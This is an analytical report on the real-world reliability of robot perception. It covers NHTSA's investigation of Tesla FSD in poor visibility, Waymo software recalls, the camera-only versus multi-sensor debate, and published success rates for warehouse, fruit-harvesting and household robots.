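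Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and added software to detect when camera visibility was too poor. NHTSA is investigating that software. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified from Tesla's responses, NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Sünderhauf and colleagues' call for calibrated uncertainty applies here because a driver who is warned five seconds earlier can take over.

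Tesla began work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that "direct photon counting" had eliminated the problem of glare. The term apparently means using the camera's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail that processing discards, but it can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum reading, and it doesn't remove fog.

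In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, including the one about that document. The agency appears not to have published a conclusion in the case as of early December 2026.

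Nine crashes are too few to give a crash rate, and NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor. Human drivers also crash in glare and fog. But Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help compare the number of crashes with the distance driven.

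### Waymo's recalls: seeing and deciding

Waymo has recalled its software repeatedly since 2024. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update, and the number of cars recalled includes every car running the faulty version, whether or not it malfunctioned. Waymo wrote the descriptions that follow, so they reflect what the company believes went wrong.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that detected a school bus but then made a bad decision. They slowed or stopped for the bus while its lights were flashing, then drove on before it had finished its stop. After a release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, the software could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move the car out of the way. Waymo found 12 traffic citations linked to this and no collisions. It finished installing a fix on 17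 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said that it had updated the software.

In the other case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo classes this as a failure to stop in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception may still have played a part, because the surface of muddy water doesn't show how deep the water is.

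In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck after wrongly predicting how it would move. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Cars with the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake as one another.

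Other recalls involve both kinds of failure. In May 2024 a car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes this partly to the perception software, which had given the pole a low "damage score", and partly to the map, which showed no hard road edge beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It attributes them to how the software either detected the barrier or responded to it, but gives no count for each cause.

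Freeway roadworks have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company updated the software and returned to freeways on 25 June.

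The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered construction zones near Burlingame and another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department responded by barring Waymo from the state's freeways (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later, the company filed two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One covers closed freeway lanes, which its cars had entered 11 times, and the other covers intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) puts the number of cars at 4,488 and reports that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. At the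 end of November it still had no final fix for that problem and was keeping its cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

These freeway failures don't contradict the low crash rates, because the human baseline excludes freeways. But they show that a good record on one kind of road is weak evidence of how a car will perform on another. A row of cones changes how the car must use a lane it may have driven hundreds of times, and the software has to give the cones more weight than its map.

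The remedies also show that Waymo's record depends only partly on vision. After the flood, the company first told its cars to avoid certain roads in certain weather. It corrected the map after the pole incident, and after the construction-zone incidents it planned around known roadworks and gave its remote staff more ability to help. The cars also have lidar and radar and drive only in areas that Waymo has chosen. Crash statistics reflect the combined effect of all this. Measuring each part's contribution would require removing it and keeping the rest, as in the experiments with ground-truth perception, but nobody has published crash rates from such a test on public roads.

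### Cameras alone or several sensors

The same gap in the evidence has left unresolved a long dispute over whether self-driving cars need sensors other than cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to do the same. Cameras are also cheap, and using only one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between readings from different kinds.

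Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that today's networks can do it as well as a brain. The best recent evidence for Tesla is that its Model Y was the first car to pass NHTSA's new driver-assistance tests (The Next Web, 2026). This shows that a camera-based car can meet a demanding official standard, but the tests cover simpler functions than FSD, and passing them doesn't show that the car could drive without supervision. Tesla also publishes statistics to support its claim that FSD is far safer than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) called them misleading and incomplete in a letter to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation.

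The argument for using several kinds of sensor is that they tend to fail in different conditions. Suppose a camera misses one hazard in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one hazard in 100,000. A second camera adds much less if the same sun blinds both. However, a car that brakes whenever either sensor signals a hazard will also react to the false alarms of both. Removing radar doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms, though. According to *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, a blog post by the car accessory seller Basenor, NHTSA closed an investigation in July 2026 into sudden unexplained braking. It found no pattern of collisions, according to the post, but pointed to the switch to cameras alone as a likely factor in the braking.

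Musk has reportedly accepted part of this argument. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises Electrek's reporting, says he conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone. He objected at the time that no radar was good enough.

Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence that a car with several sensors can drive without a person at the wheel. It doesn't prove that the car needs all of them, since Waymo also differs from Tesla in its maps, its remote staff and its choice of roads. The Tempe crash shows that lidar and radar don't protect anyone if the software discards their measurements. In fog, dust and low sun, the physics and NHTSA's preliminary findings both support adding a sensor that doesn't depend on visible light. Whether adding one helps in clear weather is an open question. Some of the missing evidence may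 already exist in the test records behind "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA has requested from Tesla.

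## Operating records: warehouses, farms and homes

Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to a regulator, but most figures on robots in warehouses, farms and homes come from the robots' builders. The builders decide which trials to count and what to call a success, so the robots are hard to compare.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated 14 very different tasks on one scale, according to what the best available robot could do without human control.

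| Rating | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially, and it pays | Picking varied items in a warehouse, working underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a few real places | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Most of the needed abilities work in controlled places | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
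| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Early research | Only fragments of the job work | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |

The main finding is that autonomy works where people control the setting or where small errors do little harm. A robot 50 cm wide has 20 cm to spare on each side of a 90 cm doorway, so it can be 10 cm off and still get through. A gripper that opens to 10 cm has only 1.5 cm to spare on each side of a 7 cm glass, so the same error would make it miss the glass or knock it over. Warehouse picking also needs precision, but engineers can design the building around the robot.

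The ratings are judgements that depend on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. They rated package sorting "validated in lab" because they knew of no real deployment. Their evidence was a one-hour video in which Figure's humanoid handled packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, about four times slower than a worker. Amazon's robots had by then been lifting millions of packages a day off conveyor belts for years, but the rated task also includes turning packages to expose the barcode and spreading out plastic ones.

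### Warehouses

Amazon's Robin robots pick packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and put them on small wheeled robots that carry them away. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe how Robin perceives the pile. Its software receives colour and depth images, and a neural network segments the packages and labels the packaging material. The software then fits a plane to each package's depth readings. A close fit means a flat surface, on which the arm's eight suction cups are more likely to seal.

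Next, the software generates several possible picks. A smaller learned model predicts each one's chance of success from measurements such as the package's height, its flatness, the number of cups in use and how squarely they meet the surface. The arm carries out the highest-ranked pick it can reach without a collision. Robin doesn't have to identify what is inside a package, which makes its job much easier than finding a mug in a kitchen.

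Li and colleagues also tried to predict success from a colour picture alone. Given one successful and one failed pick, this network scored the successful one higher 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model that used measurements did so 75.5% of the time. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) describes a larger pretrained network that also receives depth and the location of each pick, and Amazon's researchers report that it can beat the smaller model. The earlier network therefore probably did poorly more because it lacked information than because learned vision fails in general.

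The published success rates vary a good deal, even for the same kind of robot.

| Robot | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Robin in daily use | Over 200 million | 98% |
| Robin, best method in a fleet-wide comparison | 1.16 million | 93.7% |
| Robin-type robots in test cells, best method | 1 million | 98.2% |
| Amazon's stowing robot | 100,000 | 85.9% |
| Supermarket-stocking robot | 724 | Over 98% |

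The test-cell result comes from *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025). Small learned corrections to each planned pick cut missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%. The 98.2% in the table leaves out two other problems. In about 4.5% of cases the robot found no pick it could carry out, and in 0.9% it picked up more than one package. If the three kinds of failure never overlap, the total failure rate was about 7%.

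Even a low failure rate produces many failures at Amazon's scale. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin robots handle up to 6 million packages a day. At that volume, a 98% success rate means roughly 120,000 missed picks a day. The robot can try again if the package stays on the belt, but a person has to deal with it if it falls off.

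Stowing items on crowded shelves is harder. Amazon's shelves are fabric bins with elastic bands across the front, whose white mesh partly hides the contents. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images of bins with and without bands. The training labels always gave the items' outlines and depth as if the bands were absent, so the networks learned to estimate both despite the bands. With two cameras, the system's average depth error was 1.16 cm, compared with 2.14 cm for a method that used one image.

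The robot also has to estimate how much room it can make by pushing items aside. A camera can't measure how far a stack of T-shirts will compress, and from images alone the robot underestimated the room by 3.6 cm on average. When it also had force and position readings from an earlier push in the same bin, the average error fell almost to zero, although individual estimates still varied by about 3.4 cm.

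People labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts to stow an item. The robot succeeded in 85.86%, gave up but kept hold of the item in 9.31%, dropped something in 3.77%, damaged something in 0.24%, and had other faults in 0.82%. It succeeded in 91% of attempts when the item fitted into free space and 67% when the robot had to push things aside. Hudson and colleagues expected many of the harmless failures, because the planner allows risky attempts so that the robot can work faster. The robot stowed 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243.

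Neither Amazon study gives the share of failures due to perception. Li and colleagues attribute a sizeable portion of their prediction model's mistakes to hardware, such as faulty suction cups. Hudson and colleagues attribute 19% of dropped items to bands that the robot had not fully pulled aside. They also describe a failure that involved both perception and pushing. A plastic package, partly hidden from the camera below the lip of a bin, jammed the other items when the robot pushed.

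*From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) tested a robot that stocked supermarket shelves in 70 tasks of about ten items each. Every picking failure came from misidentifying a product that had no detector trained specially for it. Nine tasks were not fully successful, mostly because small errors in reading printed markers led to slightly wrong placements. Vision was clearly this robot's weak point, but training more detectors may be enough to fix the picking failures.

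None of the Amazon success rates reaches the 99% or more that roboticists gave Rivière and Denain in interviews. That estimate may still be compatible with the operating logs if it includes retries. If a robot misses 1.8% of picks and each second try has the same chance of success, it will pick 99.97% of items within two tries. The roboticists may also have had easier jobs in mind, such as unloading cardboard boxes. But for a first attempt at a mixed pile of packages, the published counts are better evidence than the interviews, and they suggest a success rate of about 98% at best.

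### Farms

*Harvesting robots for high value crops*, a 2014 review of 50 robots, describes robotic fruit picking before deep learning. On average, the robots located 85% of the fruit, detached 75% of what they tried to pick, and harvested 66% overall, taking 33 seconds per fruit. Performance had not improved in three decades, and nobody had commercialised any of the 50. These averages suggest that if the robots had located every fruit but detached them no better, they would still have harvested only about 75%.

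Later reviews report faster robots and somewhat higher success rates. *A Survey of Robotic Harvesting Systems and Enabling Technologies* (2022) gives success rates of 80% to 90% for apples, at 6 to 16 seconds each, and over 75% for strawberries, at 6 to 10 seconds each. *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods*, a 2026 review, gives 6 to 8 seconds per apple and cites success rates of 82.4% in well-pruned young orchards and 65.2% in older ones. The gap between those orchards is as large as the apparent progress since 2014, so comparing averages can't settle how much deep learning helped.

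Trials by a single team are more informative. *Lessons Learnt from Field Trials of a Robotic Sweet Pepper Harvester* (2017) describes a robot that detected peppers but not their stems. It harvested 46% of the peppers in an ordinary crop and 58% after people modified the crop, for example by removing leaves. The team then added a neural network to find the stem, where the robot has to cut. *A Sweet Pepper Harvesting Robot for Protected Cropping Environments* (2018) reports a 76.5% success rate in a modified crop. This is fairly good evidence that better perception raised harvest success, though other differences between the trials may have contributed. The robot took about 37 seconds per pepper, compared with 33 before.

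Learned detectors can still miss a lot of fruit. In *Design and Evaluation of a Modular Robotic Plum Harvesting System* (2020), a hand-written colour rule was "not at all effective". The neural network that replaced it gave few false alarms but found too few plums to be practical.

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) used a network pretrained on images and text and prompted with the word "apple". Further training on fruit raised its average precision on orchard photographs from 0.750 to 0.950. The robot then succeeded in 80.0% of 1,738 attempts in two commercial orchards in Washington State, with each arm taking 7.5 seconds.

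*Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports almost the same success rate for the previous version, 80.7% in one orchard and 79.7% in another. But those figures count an apple as a success even if picking it took several attempts, while the new trial counted every attempt separately. The similar figures therefore probably understate how well the new robot performs relative to the old one.

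The 80% also excludes apples the robot never tried to pick. With the settings its builders chose, the detector found 81% of the labelled apples in their photographs. If a robot attempts 81% of the apples and picks 80% of those, it harvests 65%, which is almost exactly the 2014 average. This estimate is low because picking one apple can uncover another and the robot keeps taking new pictures. But it shows how a robot with an excellent detector by 2014 standards can still leave a lot of fruit unpicked.

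Leaves also make it harder to measure where an apple is. The builders compared images of the same 124 apples with and without something in front of them. The average depth error was 1.1 mm for apples in plain view and 8.9 mm for partly hidden ones, and the error exceeded 27 mm for one in 20 of the hidden apples. In the orchard, the robot missed apples behind dense leaves or misjudged their position. It also failed in ways that better detection wouldn't prevent, such as when leaves blocked the suction cup or a branch moved the apple during the approach.

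In *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026), a robot picked fruit held in place by magnets. It succeeded 88.5% of the time when leaves hid less than a quarter of the fruit, and 76% when they hid more than three quarters, taking roughly twice as long per fruit on average. When a leaf blocked the view, the robot kept aiming at the last position it had measured, which usually worked because the fruit hardly moved. Real fruit hangs from branches that the arm may push, so hidden fruit is probably harder to pick than it was in this test.

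Fruit that grows in clusters adds another difficulty, because one fruit hides the next. *End-Effector Technologies for Fruit Harvesting Robots*, a 2026 review, calls clustering and hidden fruit the main causes of failure for such crops. The robot in *Development of a Tomato Harvesting Robot* (Kuga, Yokoue and colleagues, 2026) harvested 45% of 159 target tomatoes in a commercial greenhouse. *Edge-deployable greenhouse tomato cluster harvesting robot integrating YOLOv8n-BiFPN-WIoU and ROS-based autonomous control* (2026) reports success in 94.6% of 500 greenhouse trials. That robot cut off whole clusters, so it didn't have to separate one tomato from its neighbours.

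A farmer may need a higher success rate than most of these robots achieve. Ting (2018) calculated that a kiwifruit harvester in New Zealand would have to pick at least 95% of green fruit, and 97% of the more valuable gold fruit, to break even. Prices and labour costs differ for other crops, but an 80% success rate may still be too low to sell a robot.

### Homes

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already common. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for these machines at $10 billion but give no figures on how often owners have to rescue them. Their work fits the pattern of jobs in which small mistakes do little harm, since a vacuum can bump gently into a chair leg, turn and carry on.

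Robots that handle household objects are much less reliable. The table gives the companies' own results. Rivière and Denain collected all of them except Figure's, which came later.

| Job | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% success |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% success |
| Difficult household challenges, such as using a key | Physical Intelligence | About 52% success |
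| Folding towels for ten commercial clients | DYNA Robotics | 99% passed a quality check |
| Tidying, bed-making and towel-folding in 30 unfamiliar homes | Figure | 56% success |

DYNA's robot has the best operating record in the table, with more than 200,000 towels folded in three months. Its task is also the least like housework, because commercial towels are uniform and the robot only has to fold them. Figure's September 2026 test is the strongest evidence about unfamiliar homes. In February, Rivière and Denain had found no sign that Figure's robot could tidy in a new place, but the September test makes their assessment of that robot out of date.

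The key-turning challenge is a good sign for vision. Its creator told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras and no force sensing, which he had expected both tasks to require. But Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. They suspect that its builders had trained it on those particular locks.

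*Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, October 2026) says no robot yet does the whole laundry, which includes sorting clothes for different washes, hanging them to dry, ironing and folding. The article suggests asking how long a robot can work before someone has to step in. Few companies publish this figure. DYNA reported no interventions in its 24-hour napkin run. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for over six months, but that people had to control them remotely in many unusual situations.

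For several chores, the only evidence is company video. One shows a humanoid watering plants by pouring water onto the leaves and the floor. In another, 1X's $20,000 robot Neo waters plants, but apparently not on its own. Newman points out that a company may film 100 attempts and publish the one that worked, arrange the scene to avoid difficulties, or edit out mistakes. Even if nobody was controlling the robot, a video can only prove that it did the task once, not how often it succeeds.

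Some discouraging figures are misleading too. The 88% failure rate for household tasks that eWeek reported matches the top team's result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark. It is therefore weak evidence of how often robots fail in real homes.

### What the success rates leave out

Large operating records can reveal rare failures that a laboratory test could miss. Amazon's stowing robot damaged something in 244 of 100,000 attempts. At that rate, there is a 61% chance of no damage occurring in a test of 200 attempts.

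Companies can also run controlled comparisons while their robots work. Amazon gave each of six ranking methods about 1.16 million Robin picks. A hand-written rule based on which packages lay on top failed on 7.7% of picks, while choosing the pick with the best predicted chance of success failed on 6.3%. With so many picks on the same fleet, chance can't explain the difference. Most operating records have no such comparison, so it's unclear from them how much of an improvement came from better vision rather than a better gripper or an easier site.

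Builders often exclude difficult cases before measuring a robot's success rate. At Amazon, a person checks each item before it reaches the stowing robot and removes unsuitable ones, such as liquids. The designers aimed for the robot to handle 80% of the warehouse's items. If it receives 80% and stows 85.9% of those on the first attempt, its first-attempt success rate across all items is about 69%. People stow the rest, so the warehouse can run well even though the robot couldn't do the whole job.

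A success rate also depends on which trials are counted. The apple robot's builders tested it on about 250 trees but evaluated 195 positions, leaving out the others because they were still adjusting the system. That's reasonable for a prototype, but if the robot had succeeded 40% of the time at 55 excluded positions, with the same number of attempts at each position, its overall success rate would have been 71% instead of 80%. A harvest success rate can also count damaged fruit as successes. After a month in cold storage, 12% to 19% of the robot-picked apples had punctures, compared with 6.5% of those picked by hand.

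Unpublished failures are harder to allow for. Companies have little reason to publish a trial that ended because the robot kept breaking down. When customers keep using a robot, Rivière and Denain sometimes infer that it is reliable. For example, they conclude that underwater robots are well over 99% reliable, although the makers publish no figures. Long use suggests that a robot is worth its cost, but it doesn't establish that the robot is reliable. Loki's cleaning robots also stayed in service for six months, and they needed remote help in many of the situations they couldn't handle.
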